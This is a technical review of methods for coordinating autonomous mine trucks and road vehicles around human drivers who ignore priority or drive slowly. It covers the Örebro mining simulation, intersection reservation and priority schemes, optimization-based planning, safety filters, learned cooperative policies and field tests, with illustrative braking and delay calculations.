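Pecora and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every vehicle respects the points it has been given. A human driver who ignores those points breaks the proof's central assumption, just as a driver who runs a red light does with RSS. The nearest thing to a violation in the researchers' tests involved two autonomous forklifts in a basement. The researchers sent a brake command that stopped both forklifts, then let only one recover. The coordinator had scheduled the other to enter a corridor first. When the reported positions showed that it was not advancing,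 the coordinator let the working forklift go first. This is useful evidence that the method copes with a stalled vehicle, but a vehicle that fails to wait is more dangerous and leaves less time to respond.

How often the coordinator updates its decisions matters too. In a simulation with up to 23 vehicles moving at once, Pecora and colleagues found that one round of calculation never took more than half a second. When they increased the interval between updates from 0.2 to 3 seconds in another test, trips took steadily longer. A mine truck at full speed covers 17 metres in three seconds, more than half of the warning distance in the Örebro simulation.

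If priorities can change freely, the method does not by itself rule out a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for another and none can move. A coordinator could in principle create one by suddenly moving a violator to the front of the order.

### Slowing or stopping for a driver who takes priority

In Case I, the coordinator reacts when the human-driven truck is 30 metres from the intersection, if the truck's speed indicates that it is not slowing down and cannot stop in time. The coordinator reassigns priority in some runs and triggers early stops in others.

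Thirty metres is a sensible threshold for treating a violation as certain. The human-driven truck needs 31.4 metres to stop from full speed, so if it is still at full speed 30 metres out, it can no longer obey the rule, and the coordinator raises no false alarms. But the AVs have the same weak brakes, so by the time the violation is certain, an AV at a similar distance cannot stop either.

The study's speeds and braking rates are enough to calculate which AVs cannot avoid being in the conflict zone at the same time as the violator. The calculations here are illustrative, not findings of the study, and assume that each truck is 10 metres long and the zone is 10 metres across. The violator enters the zone 5.4 seconds after the trigger and leaves it 8.9 seconds after the trigger. An AV no more than 10 metres from the zone at the trigger can drive on and clear it before the violator arrives.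 An AV more than about 30 metres away can brake and let the violator leave first. An AV between those distances will be in the zone at the same time as the violator whether it brakes or drives on.

Braking can still make such a crash less severe. An AV that starts 25 metres away and brakes throughout enters the zone at 9 km/h instead of 20 km/h, with a fifth of the kinetic energy. The study's safety measure is the number of collisions per violation, so a crash at 9 km/h counts the same as one at full speed.

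Reacting earlier or fitting better brakes would close the gap. If the coordinator reacted when the violator was a little over 51 metres away, every AV could either stop or get through first. At that distance, however, a law-abiding driver would still have 20 metres before needing to brake, so the coordinator would sometimes hold up the AVs unnecessarily. Better brakes would avoid this trade-off, because an AV braking at 2 m/s² could stop in 8 metres and the 30-metre trigger would be early enough. Which option would help a mine more depends on how hard its loaded trucks can brake, and the braking rate in the simulation may be well below what they can achieve in an emergency.

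For AVs that are far enough away to avoid a crash, priority reassignment causes less delay than stopping. Braking from 5.6 m/s to a full stop takes 11.2 seconds, and returning to full speed takes another 18.7. A truck that kept going would cover the same distance in half the total time, so a full stop delays an AV by about 15 seconds, plus any time at a standstill. The table gives the time lost by a single AV, with the same truck length and conflict zone as before. In these calculations, a stopping AV may speed up again as soon as the violator has left the zone, even if the AV has not quite come to a halt.

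| AV's distance from the zone at the trigger | Violator at 5.6 m/s: reassignment | Violator at 5.6 m/s: early stop | Violator at 1.0 m/s: reassignment | Violator at 1.0 m/s: early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2 s | 9 s | 51 s | 54 s |
| 60 m | 0 s | 9 s | 46 s | 54 s |
| 100 m | 0 s | 9 s | 37 s | 54 s |

In Case I of the simulation, reassignment did slightly better than early stops, with a few more missions completed and fewer collisions, especially on well-connected maps. The simulation gave no conclusive evidence that either response was better across all maps and starting positions.

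These delays should make only a small difference to the number of missions completed. Suppose a mission takes five minutes, so that three trucks complete 18 in a run, and each truck gives way six times. If stopping takes 8 seconds longer than slowing each time, the fleet loses 144 seconds in total, or about half a mission. A mine manager choosing between stopping and slowing would therefore have good reason to consider other things, such as which is easier to prove safe. *Safe mixed traffic in mining environments* (2023), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), describes another Swedish mine system, which uses an algorithm, proved correct, that stops vehicles before a potential accident. It also describes a method of safety analysis for certifying the whole system of self-driving and manual vehicles.

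### Why the unmodified fleet looks so productive

At both levels of connectivity, the unmodified fleet completed the most missions and had the highest collision rate whenever the human driver ignored priority. Taken at face value, this means that each response prevents some collisions but reduces the amount of ore the fleet hauls.

That figure is probably too high, because collisions do not seem to stop any vehicles in the simulation. The researchers write that the unmodified AVs "maintain their operation uninterrupted, without stopping", despite the violations. In a real tunnel, two trucks that collided would be out of service and block everyone behind them.

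The published statistics also support this interpretation. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the correlation between the number of missions completed and a measure of path overlap. For the unmodified fleets, the correlations in Case I and Case III are identical to three decimal places, at −0.776 on poorly connected maps and −0.771 on well-connected ones. Yet the violator in Case III is more than five times slower than the one in Case I and should hold up any AV that gets stuck behind it. In Case II, a truck at the same slow speed did hold the AVs up, and the unmodified fleet completed fewer missions than in either other case. The unmodified AVs in Cases I and III probably ignored the human-driven truck, drove through it when it was in the way, and so completed the same missions whatever its speed.

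If so, these baselines are useful as an upper limit on output that no real fleet could reach. Suppose an unmodified fleet completes 18 missions per run and a fleet that responds to violations completes 17. A crash that takes one AV out of service halfway through a run, for the rest of that run, means three fewer missions. One extra crash in every three runs would reduce the unmodified fleet's average to 17, before counting repairs, injuries or the blocked tunnel. The comparison between reassignment and early stops is less affected because both fleets try to avoid the violator, but it would also change if one of them had more crashes.

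### A driver who is too slow

In Case II, the slow driver respects priority, so the only problem is delay. AVs that share a tunnel with the slow truck have to stay behind it.

An AV loses 0.82 seconds for every metre it follows the slow truck, enough time to drive 4.6 metres at full speed. An AV that would otherwise follow the truck for 100 metres would save time by taking any clear detour less than 460 metres longer, provided the coordinator spots the truck before the AV passes the last turning. Rerouting sends AVs into tunnels that others may be using, so it saves less time as the fleet grows.

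On poorly connected maps, vehicles have no alternative route, and the researchers conclude that some loss of efficiency and safety is often unavoidable. On well-connected maps, responses that included rerouting worked best when the driver was slow. A mine that expects slow vehicles in its haulage tunnels, such as service vehicles or faulty trucks, might gain more from one extra connecting tunnel than from a better rule about who waits. But a tunnel is expensive, and the study does not compare the costs.

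Case III combines the slow driver with priority violations. Every response clearly lowered the collision rate compared with the unmodified fleet, and the improvement was more distinct than in Case I. Much of this is due to the time AVs have to react. A violator at 1.0 m/s needs 30 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. An AV less than 31.4 metres from the conflict zone can clear it within about 9 seconds, and one further away can stop. Unlike in Case I, every AV can do one or the other.

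This advantage depends on the coordinator acting early. A truck moving at 1.0 m/s can stop within one metre, so at 30 metres nobody could tell that it would not give way. If the coordinator waited until the truck could no longer stop, the warning would shrink from 30 seconds to one. The large fall in collisions suggests that the simulated coordinator acted at 30 metres, in effect using advance knowledge of what the driver would do. In a real mine, it would have to treat every slow vehicle as a possible violator or keep a record of which drivers had broken the rules before.

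When the violator was slow and the AVs' paths overlapped heavily, the AVs completed slightly more missions with early stops than with reassignment. The delays in the table would suggest the opposite, since a lone AV always loses less time by slowing. Early stops probably did better because they kept the AVs out of each other's way. An AV that creeps towards a busy intersection for 40 seconds can block tunnels that other AVs need, while one that stops further back may leave them open. The researchers did not test this explanation.

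Both responses waste time in these encounters. If the violator is 30 metres from the conflict zone and moving at 1.0 m/s, an AV up to 148 metres away could drive through at full speed and be clear before the violator arrived. It would lose no time, whereas the table shows losses of 37 to 54 seconds. The simulated coordinator immediately puts the violator first, which makes sense for a fast violator but makes AVs wait unnecessarily for a slow one. A better rule would compare arrival times and let an AV go first if it could clear the zone with a safe margin. The margin should be large, because a slow driver can speed up. Accelerating at 0.3 m/s², the violator would cover the 30 metres in about 11 seconds instead of 30.

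The researchers also write that the responses improved efficiency in the scenarios with a slow driver. They are probably comparing the responses with AVs that trail behind the slow truck, as they do in Case II and as real trucks would have to. They cannot mean an improvement over the unmodified fleet of Case III, which completed more missions than any fleet that responded.

### Path overlap density

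Layout affected the number of missions more clearly than the choice of response did. To measure it, the researchers introduced path overlap density (POD). Each point on an AV's path gets a score for how much other paths overlap there. The density of the whole layout is the sum of these scores over all AV paths, divided by the total length of the paths:

POD = (sum of the overlap scores at all points on all AV paths) / (total length of all AV paths)

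In a simplified example, each metre of path scores one point for every other AV whose path also uses it. Trucks A, B and C have paths of 300, 200 and 200 metres. All three share the last 50 metres before the ore pass, and A and B share another 100 metres. A scores 50 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 200 points, B also scores 200, and C scores 100. The density is 500 / 700, or 0.71. If C gets its own ore pass, with a path of the same length that touches neither of the others, A and B score 150 points each and C scores none, so the density falls to 300 / 700, or 0.43.

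The coordinator's operators can calculate POD before any truck moves, because the calculation requires only the map and the planned paths. For example, a mine could use it to choose between loading places for the next shift without simulating each one.

The researchers tested the measure with Spearman's rank correlation, which compared the layouts' ranking by overlap with their ranking by completed missions. The correlation would be −1 if layouts with more overlap always had fewer completed missions, and 0 if the two rankings had no tendency to rise or fall together.

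| Case and response | Missions, low connectivity | Missions, high connectivity | Collisions, low connectivity | Collisions, high connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: unmodified | −0.776 | −0.771 | 0.849 | 0.554 |
| I: reassignment | −0.824 | −0.816 | 0.737 | 0.433 |
| I: early stops | −0.827 | −0.805 | 0.810 | 0.519 |
| II: unmodified | −0.830 | −0.769 | – | – |
| II: rerouting | – | −0.773 | – | – |
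| III: unmodified | −0.776 | −0.771 | 0.793 | 0.740 |
| III: reassignment | −0.781 | −0.781 | 0.436 | 0.282 |
| III: early stops | −0.804 | −0.762 | 0.269 | 0.300 |
| III: rerouting and reassignment | – | −0.776 | – | 0.380 |
| III: rerouting and early stops | – | −0.772 | – | 0.356 |

More overlap correlates strongly with fewer missions, and the correlation barely changes with how the AVs respond to the violator.

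The correlations with collisions vary much more. In Case I they fall only a little when the AVs respond, which fits the calculation that a trigger at 30 metres comes too late for many AVs. In Case III they fall from about 0.75 to between 0.27 and 0.44, so overlap predicts collisions less well once the AVs have time to avoid them. A lower correlation does not itself mean fewer collisions, but if most layouts have hardly any collisions, chance has more influence on their ranking.

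Differences in distance may also explain the effect attributed to overlap. The researchers note that AVs placed closer to an ore pass have shorter paths and less overlap, and complete more missions. A truck with a shorter trip would complete more missions in half an hour even with no other traffic in the tunnels. Comparing layouts with equal path lengths and different amounts of overlap would separate the two effects. Three of the ten maps had two ore passes instead of one, and the fleets did consistently better on them, but a second ore pass is likely to shorten trips as well as spread the trucks out.

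All the correlations are statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests assume that the 100 layouts are independent. The layouts come from ten maps, and those on the same map share the same tunnels, so the evidence that POD works on a new map is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. The researchers say they have not yet tested POD systematically at other map scales or with other proportions of AVs to human-driven vehicles.

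### One driver who always offends

The programmed driver in Cases I and III ignores priority at every opportunity. This produces plenty of violations to study, but it also makes the driver predictable. A coordinator could always let that truck go first and plan around it from the start of the shift. Real drivers break the rules only occasionally, and may brake at the last moment when they see a truck coming. None of the three cases includes a human driver who follows all the rules, so the study cannot measure how much the AVs would lose by reacting to people who were going to give way.

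Counting collisions per violation can mislead when drivers travel at different speeds. In half an hour, a truck at 5.6 m/s covers up to 10 kilometres and a truck at 1.0 m/s up to 1.8. If both meet an intersection every 100 metres and violate priority at each, the fast driver commits about 100 violations and the slow one 18. If 10% of violations end in a collision, the fast driver would have about 10 collisions and the slow one fewer than two. To compare how dangerous the two drivers are, a mine manager needs the number of collisions per hour.

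The study compares responses using trendlines of missions and collisions against POD. A higher line is better for missions, and a lower one is better for collisions. Where the lines nearly coincide, as they often do here, a reader cannot tell a small real advantage from noise. Every response ran on the same layouts, so the study could also have counted how often one response beat another. That count would be stronger evidence for a claim of "slightly better" than the gap between two lines. For example, if reassignment and early stops were equally good, the chance of either one finishing ahead in 61 or more of 100 layouts would be less than 5%.

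The experiment also used only three AVs and one violator, a small sample of mine traffic. In a larger fleet, an AV that stops can hold up several others behind it, so the difference between slowing and stopping may grow. The coordinator can handle many more vehicles, since Pecora and colleagues tested it with 23 moving at once, and its software is publicly available. The original version, *coordination_oru*, includes a basic two-dimensional simulator, and *Multi-robot Coordination package* is a Python version from July 2026. Repeating the experiment with a driver who offends once in twenty crossings, and with collisions that block the tunnel, would address its two biggest weaknesses.

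The group has moved towards predicting what drivers will do. The Örebro University profile of Olga Mironenko, a doctoral student who worked on the study, describes research on machine-learning systems that respond to human driving behaviour in real time. It lists one earlier paper, on human interaction with automated fleets in mines, from an October 2024 workshop, and no later one. Prediction could help most in Case I, where an AV needs about 20 metres more warning than it gets by waiting until it is certain what the driver will do.

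Another Swedish university, Luleå University of Technology, has begun trials in real tunnels. Its *Major step toward fully autonomous underground mining* (2026) reports large-scale field trials of autonomous vehicles with the equipment maker Epiroc and the simulation company Algoryx at a test mine in Kvarntorp, outside Örebro. The scenarios included mixed traffic, blocked tunnels and simulated rockfalls. Such trials can provide the braking rates of loaded trucks and the delay between a driver's action and the fleet's response. The choice between slowing and stopping depends most on these two figures.

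## Other ways to coordinate AVs around unpredictable human drivers

When the driver in the Örebro simulation takes priority at normal speed, the coordinator reacts so late that some AVs can no longer stop. Researchers have developed other coordination methods for intersections, merges and enclosed work sites, and most are designed to allow for some human unpredictability. They differ in how much they rely on the driver. A reservation system works only if people clear the intersection on time, while the most flexible planner works as long as they stay within a range of speeds. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, apart from some experiments with miniature cars and a test on a public road.

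### Reserving time and space at an intersection

In 2004 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed an intersection without traffic lights for AVs. Each approaching AV requests a reservation from a controller for exclusive use of certain patches of the intersection at certain moments. If another vehicle has already reserved any of those patches for the same time, the controller rejects the request, and the AV slows down and tries again.

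Human drivers cannot send reservation requests or keep to a slot timed to a fraction of a second. *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (Qian, Gregoire and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to include them. Dresner and Stone's 2007 system brings back the traffic light and gives each lane a short green phase in turn. Human-driven cars may cross only on green, but AVs facing a red light can still reserve a path and go. In a 2013 system by Conde Bento and colleagues, the controller reserves a slot for each arriving human-driven car and uses the light to signal when the driver should go.

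A driver who runs the red light has no reservation, and the controller may have given the same space to an AV. A law-abiding driver can also block an AV's path by stalling in the intersection. Suppose an AV travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) can brake at 4 m/s², and therefore needs 18 metres to stop. Its slot begins one second after a human-driven car should have left. When the car's time runs out, the AV is 12 metres away. If the car is still there, the AV will hit it at about 25 km/h even if it brakes at once. The AV could avoid this if its own sensors had already shown that the car was not moving, but then the sensors, not the reservation, would be keeping it safe.

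A gap of at least 1.5 seconds between the two slots would give this AV room to stop. Qian and colleagues object that such margins reduce the risk without removing it, and every added margin lowers the number of vehicles that can cross. Margins also do not help with a red-light runner, whose arrival is not in the schedule.

### An AV at the head of the queue

Qian and colleagues assign vehicles an order instead of time slots. Their controller maintains a priority graph, in which each vehicle is a point and an arrow from vehicle A to vehicle B means that A goes first. Every AV drives so that it can stop in time even if all the vehicles with priority over it suddenly brake as hard as they can. So if a car stalls in the intersection, the AVs behind it in the order have to wait, but they do not hit it.

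An AV sends a request when it comes within 50 metres of the intersection. The controller admits it if it can cross at full acceleration behind everyone already admitted, and otherwise it waits at the stop line. Roadside sensors detect human-driven cars and send requests on their behalf. The controller admits a human-driven car in either of two situations:

- Every vehicle with priority over it has already cleared the point where their paths cross, or is ahead of it on the same path.
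- It is following an AV on the same path, as part of a "virtual platoon" of vehicles with consecutive places in the order.

In all other cases, a red light or a waiting vehicle in front stops the human driver. AVs ignore the light and follow the controller's instructions.

The virtual platoon is the most useful idea here. The AV at the front follows the order by slowing down for vehicles that should go first. The drivers behind it have to slow down too, so they keep to the order without knowing it exists. Qian and colleagues prove that these rules prevent collisions, provided that human drivers keep a safe distance, do not overtake, stay on their expected path and obey the red light.

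The protection works only when an AV is at the front of the queue. If 30% of vehicles are AVs, spread at random through the traffic, a human driver will be at the front of seven queues out of ten. On a quiet road, a human driver may have nobody in front even if AVs are common. Only the red light then keeps that driver out of the intersection, as at any ordinary junction.

At the speed and braking rate that Qian and colleagues used, the same as in the reservation example, a car still at full speed 18 metres from the line can no longer stop, and it enters 1.5 seconds later. The controller could respond with priority reassignment, moving the violator to the front of the order, but AVs within 18 metres of the crossing point could not give way in time. A virtual platoon can also break up if an impatient driver swings around the leading AV or turns from the wrong lane.

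Qian and colleagues tested the system in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, at an intersection of four roads with three lanes each. They programmed human-driven cars to stop at random inside the intersection, and no collisions occurred. This supports the claim that the method copes with stalled cars better than reservations do. But the simulated drivers all obeyed the light, so the experiment did not test red-light running. In traffic with 5% human-driven vehicles, average travel time was not much longer than with AVs alone.

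### Planning for the fastest and the slowest driver

At enclosed work sites such as ports, mines and quarries, a coordinator can know the route of every vehicle, including those with human drivers. In *On Optimization-Based Coordination of Automated Vehicles in Confined Sites*, Kojchev (2024) uses these routes to plan the movements of automated vehicles around human-driven ones. The plan does not depend on human drivers obeying a crossing order, but it assumes that their pace is between that of a cautious driver and that of an aggressive one.

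1. For each conflict zone on the human driver's route, the coordinator calculates the earliest time at which an aggressive driver could enter and the latest time at which a cautious driver would leave.
2. It chooses the order in which vehicles will use each zone, by solving a simplified version of the whole planning problem.
3. With that order fixed, it calculates how fast each AV should travel along its entire route, for instance to save energy or time. An AV must leave a shared zone before the human driver's earliest entry or enter it after the latest exit.
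4. A controller steers each AV along its plan. The coordinator repeats the earlier steps when a vehicle strays from its plan, when a set time has passed or when a new vehicle enters the site.

Suppose a human-driven truck averages between 4 and 8 m/s and must travel 20 metres from the edge of the zone before its tail is clear. The table shows how long the coordinator must keep AVs out.

| Truck's distance from the zone | Earliest entry | Latest exit | Time closed to AVs |
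|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 25 s | 55 s | 30 s |
| 100 m | 12.5 s | 30 s | 17.5 s |
| 40 m | 5 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| At the edge | 0 s | 5 s | 5 s |

The truck will occupy the zone for five seconds at most, so a plan made when it is 200 metres away is very cautious. Much of that caution adds no delay, because the closed period shrinks each time the coordinator recalculates. An AV that was going to wait for the full 30 seconds can speed up once the truck's arrival time is clearer.

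A truck driver who goes first without right-of-way causes no conflict if the truck's speed stays within the assumed range, because the AVs keep out of the zone for the whole time the truck could be in it. In the mine simulation, AVs always waited for a slow violator. This method avoids that weakness by letting an AV go ahead of a slow truck if it can clear the zone before the earliest time the truck could arrive.

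Problems begin when a driver's speed is outside the assumed range. A truck that covers the last 100 metres at 10 m/s enters the zone after 10 seconds, 2.5 seconds before the coordinator's earliest estimate. An AV timed to leave just before that estimate would still be in the zone. Assuming a wider range of speeds prevents this but keeps the zone closed for longer. With a range of 2 to 10 m/s, the coordinator would have to close the zone for 90 seconds instead of 30 when the truck is 200 metres away.

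Recalculation corrects many such errors, because each new plan starts from the truck's actual position. It helps less once a vehicle is within a preset distance of a zone. The coordinator then no longer changes that vehicle's place in the order there, since the vehicles might be unable to comply, and the AVs can only adjust their speed. Kojchev suggests adding a separate safety monitor that could override the plan, but leaves this for future work.

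The coordinator can also use an AV to control a human driver indirectly, much as in a virtual platoon. Where two routes merge, an AV that goes first sets the pace for the human-driven truck behind it. This makes the truck's arrival at the next conflict zone easier to predict, so the coordinator can close that zone for a shorter time. The method works only while the driver stays behind the AV, which is more likely on a narrow haul road than on a street with two lanes.

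Kojchev's assumptions suit a managed site better than a public road. Human-driven vehicles must follow known routes and carry communication equipment, motion sensors and precise satellite positioning. An underground mine would need a different positioning system, since satellite signals do not reach the tunnels. The method also leaves out communication delays.

Kojchev, Hult and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Based Coordination of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Confined Sites*, tested the method in simulations that repeatedly updated the plan. The coordinator adjusted to the human drivers, partly controlled them through the AVs ahead, and used less energy than an alternative method. These simulations show that the method works with the kinds of driver it was built for. They don't show how often it would fail with a driver outside the assumed range, which matters more for a mine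 with habitual rule-breakers.

Frequent replanning requires fast calculation. Six vehicles can pass through one conflict zone in 720 orders, and ten vehicles in more than 3.6 million. *Optimal Coordination Methods for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Faris, 2025) therefore develops shortcuts for revising the order at intersections without signals, with AVs leading human-driven cars. In simulations, the shortcuts gave nearly optimal results and could be a hundred times faster than standard solvers. Faster calculation lets a coordinator respond sooner to a surprise, but it does not shorten braking distances.

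### Correcting a merging plan with a safety filter

*Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes planning for the human driver's most likely behaviour and correcting the plan if the driver does something else. This avoids planning for every speed in a wide range, which would badly delay traffic on a busy motorway ramp.

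In one system, a coordinator tracks every vehicle on the last 300 metres before two roads merge. When an AV enters this stretch, it predicts when each human-driven car will reach the merge point, assuming that the car copies the movements of the car in front after a short delay, or holds its speed if no car is in front. The AV then finds the earliest arrival time that leaves at least two seconds between itself and any car from the other road, and plans a smooth approach that uses little energy.

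While the AV follows this plan, a safety filter checks its distance from the vehicle ahead. For this purpose, a car on the other road counts as if it were in the AV's own lane, at the same distance from the merge point. The filter uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the situation is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. The AV may let this number fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so that it never becomes negative. In this case, the rule limits the AV's acceleration *a*:

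*a* ≤ (*u* − *v*) / *T* + *k* × [(*D* − *s*) / *T* − *v*]

Here *v* is the AV's speed and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. *D* is the distance between their rear bumpers, *s* is the distance to keep at a standstill, and *T* is the minimum time gap. The expression in square brackets is the barrier function, which measures how much faster the AV could travel without being too close. The constant *k* determines how quickly the AV may use up that margin. If the plan calls for more acceleration than the formula allows, the AV follows the formula.

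Le and colleagues set *s* to 7 metres, *T* to 1 second and *k* to 0.6 per second. Suppose the AV is travelling at 24 m/s, 35 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. The margin in square brackets is 28 − 24 = 4 m/s, so the acceleration limit is −4 + 0.6 × 4 = −1.6 m/s². The AV is still at a safe distance, but it has to brake gently because it is closing in. If both cars were doing 24 m/s at the same distance, the first term would be zero and the AV could accelerate at up to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 m/s².

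When a human driver pushes in at the merge, the AV therefore slows down progressively. This in effect reassigns priority to the driver without a separate decision about who is at fault. The guarantee holds only if the AV can brake as hard as the formula requires, and Le and colleagues limited braking to 3 m/s². Suppose the AV is at the edge of safety, 31 metres behind a 5-metre car, with both travelling at 24 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s². Braking at only 3 m/s², the AV hits it at about 51 km/h. An AV able to brake at 8 m/s² without delay would stay safe, so the filter needs access to the vehicle's full emergency braking.

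The filter can also miss speeding drivers because, as Le and colleagues define it, it considers only vehicles that entered the 300-metre stretch before the AV. Suppose an AV enters at a steady 22 m/s, and a speeder doing a steady 35 m/s enters on the other road four seconds later. The speeder reaches the merge point 12.6 seconds after the AV entered, only a second before the AV gets there. Continuously updating the list of relevant vehicles would fix this.

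In the simulations, AVs without the filter came very close to human-driven cars, and AVs with it avoided these conflicts. The simulated human drivers varied but were fairly considerate, since they aimed for a two-second gap and adjusted their speed to cars on the other road. In heavy traffic, average travel time was 11% lower with only AVs on the road than with only human-driven cars. This comparison does not measure the benefit of coordinating AVs around human drivers.

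### Training AVs to value other vehicles' progress

The methods so far rely on rules that engineers wrote. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, had AVs learn by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward for other vehicles' progress as well as their own. The total reward is

*R* = *r* cos *φ* + *s* sin *φ*

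where *r* is the AV's own reward, *s* is the reward of the vehicles around it, and the angle *φ* sets the balance. At 0° the AV is entirely selfish, and at 90° it counts only the others. Suppose that slowing down costs an AV 2 points and gains nearby vehicles 5. A selfish AV would not slow down. At 45° the total is −1.4 + 3.5 = 2.1 points, so it would. The best results came from an angle between the extremes.

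The simulated AVs have to help a human-driven car join or leave a motorway among aggressive drivers. One AV can slow down and hold back the drivers behind it, while AVs further ahead speed up to open a gap. Each AV decides for itself whether to change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on as before. The AVs share what they observe but not what they intend to do.

Because a learned policy can make dangerous choices, Valiente and colleagues added a safety check based on time-to-collision. The AV simulates its preferred action for a few steps. If that action would bring it too close to a collision, the AV checks its next choice, and if every action is unsafe, it takes the least dangerous one. The check's reliability depends on how accurately it predicts what other drivers will do in those few steps.

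Altruistic AVs outperformed selfish ones by a wider margin as the human drivers became more aggressive, both in avoiding crashes and in distance travelled. This suggests that cooperation between AVs is most valuable around aggressive drivers. However, the researchers deliberately chose situations in which the car could not merge or exit safely without help from AVs. Ordinary traffic has fewer of these situations, so the average benefit would be smaller.

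"Aggressive" also has a narrow meaning here. The most aggressive simulated drivers kept a time gap of half a second, accelerated hard and changed lanes without regard for the cars behind them. But they had the same desired speed as the cautious drivers, 30 m/s, and the scenarios had no red lights to run. They also followed fixed rules, so they could not learn that AVs would make room for them.

### Experiments with miniature cars

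Miniature cars let researchers test coordination on real hardware safely and cheaply. Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019), in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, built 16 cars at 1:24 scale for about $76 each and drove them around a two-lane indoor track. Cameras tracked the cars, and a central workstation ran a separate driving program for each one.

In the main experiment, all 16 cars drove automatically, and one stopped after 20 seconds to block its lane. The researchers compared cars that acted independently with cars that announced their lane changes so that others could make room. The independent cars formed a queue of up to five, while the cooperating cars kept moving.

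| Driving style of all the cars | Independent | Cooperative | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.245 cars per second | 0.330 cars per second | 35% |
| Aggressive | 0.277 cars per second | 0.393 cars per second | 42% |

"Aggressive" refers to software settings such as faster acceleration, and no human drove in these runs. The figures therefore show how a fleet can get past an obstacle, not how it responds to a driver who breaks the rules. The 42% is also less certain than the 35%, because throughput varied widely in the aggressive cooperative run (standard deviation 0.211 cars per second).

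In a separate run, a person used a joystick to drive one car among ten automated cars. The University of Cambridge's *Can cars talk to each other?*, a press release about the work, says the person drove aggressively and the other cars gave way, which improved safety. Hyldmar and colleagues plot the cars' paths in this run but report no collision rate or throughput, so it is only a demonstration.

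The small scale also makes evasion easier. At the track speed of 0.4 m/s, a miniature car braking at 0.5 m/s² stops in 16 centimetres, less than its own length. A full-size car travelling at the equivalent speed of about 35 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs more than 11 metres, over twice its length.

*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) describes four larger miniature cars that repeatedly cross an intersection under a central controller. If one car switches to its backup mode, the controller suspends the schedule and all the cars stop. Cars rarely switched to backup mode, and when they did, it was usually because of a flat battery.

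The simplest early stop is to stop everyone, and it might delay traffic less than one would expect. Hu reports a rate of 3.2 red-light violations an hour for US intersections. At that rate, a 20-second stop for each violation would take up about one minute in every hour. False alarms and the time queues need to get moving again would add to this. AVs too close to stop would need a different response, since an order to halt could leave them in the violator's path.

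### Trajectories and warnings from the roadside

Full-size tests of this kind of coordination on public roads are rare. In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the FZI research centre reported one in 2026, at a busy intersection with traffic lights in Braunschweig. They believe it was the first in which roadside equipment prescribed AVs' trajectories on public urban roads. In an earlier field test by another group, the infrastructure sent AVs only the times when they could use each conflict zone, and the AVs planned their own movements.

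At an intersection in Braunschweig, cameras, radar and laser scanners on poles and street lights track everyone. A roadside computer combines their data with the positions that the AVs transmit. It predicts how people will move, plans compatible trajectories for all the AVs and sends them by radio. Each AV checks its trajectory for safety before following it, and keeps its own plan in case the connection fails. After the intersection, the AV's own software takes over again.

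Two research cars drove through the intersection in ordinary traffic. After sending its position, an AV received a matching trajectory in a median of 49 milliseconds and a maximum of 69, and no messages were lost. At 50 km/h, a car travels just under a metre in 69 milliseconds. The cars never braked harder than 1.4 m/s² in the reported manoeuvres, and the people on board did not notice the changes of control.

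These results show that radio and computing delays need not prevent a roadside coordinator from responding to a violator, but not how well it would respond. Mizdrak and colleagues report no encounter with a rule-breaking driver, and they did not test very dense traffic, sudden obstructions of the sensors' view or deliberate communication failures. Their planner predicts the movement of human-driven cars mainly from the vehicles in front of them, which helps little in recognizing a driver about to run a red light.

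The same roadside equipment also broadcasts a list of the road users it detects, with their positions and speeds. These messages could warn an AV about a violator it cannot yet see. In the earlier example, an AV and a human-driven car both approach a crossing at 50 km/h and are equally far away. If a building hides the car until it is 10 metres from the crossing, the AV has 0.7 seconds left and would have to brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time.

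A driver still at full speed 32 metres from the crossing can no longer stop before it with firm braking. If roadside sensors have a clear view of the car, they can send a warning at that moment. With the longest delay measured in Braunschweig, the warning would reach the AV 31 metres from the crossing, and the AV could then stop by braking at 3.1 m/s². The warning gains the AV about 1.5 seconds, and the radio delay takes up less than a tenth of a second.

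This calculation leaves out the time the sensors need to detect the car and estimate its speed. It also assumes that the AV acts at 32 metres, when the driver may only be braking late. If the fleet waits until the violation is certain, at 16 metres, the radio delay leaves the AV 15 metres to stop. It must then brake at 6.4 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but allows almost no room for error.

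## Tests of single vehicles confronted with a violation

An AV that meets a rule-breaking driver has to brake or steer by itself, even when a coordinator is helping. Its crash record depends on how often it creates dangerous situations and how well it responds to those created by others. A human driver's violation tests only the response, so an AV that always follows the rules can still perform poorly in these tests.

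Safety researchers at Waymo call the road user who makes the first surprising move the initiator, and the one who has to react the responder. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues define these roles separately from fault and right of way. A driver who runs a red light is an initiator, but so is one who has priority and stops unexpectedly in moving traffic. An AV can therefore go from responder to initiator within seconds. If it brakes hard for a car that was about to stop anyway, it may initiate a crash with the driver behind.

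Engineers at the University of Michigan have tested how Autoware, an open-source driving system, responds to drivers who ignore right-of-way or speed rules, both in simulation and on a test track. Waymo has placed its own software in reconstructions of fatal crashes, both as the driver who initiated the crash and as the driver who had to respond.

### How the Michigan researchers select dangerous encounters

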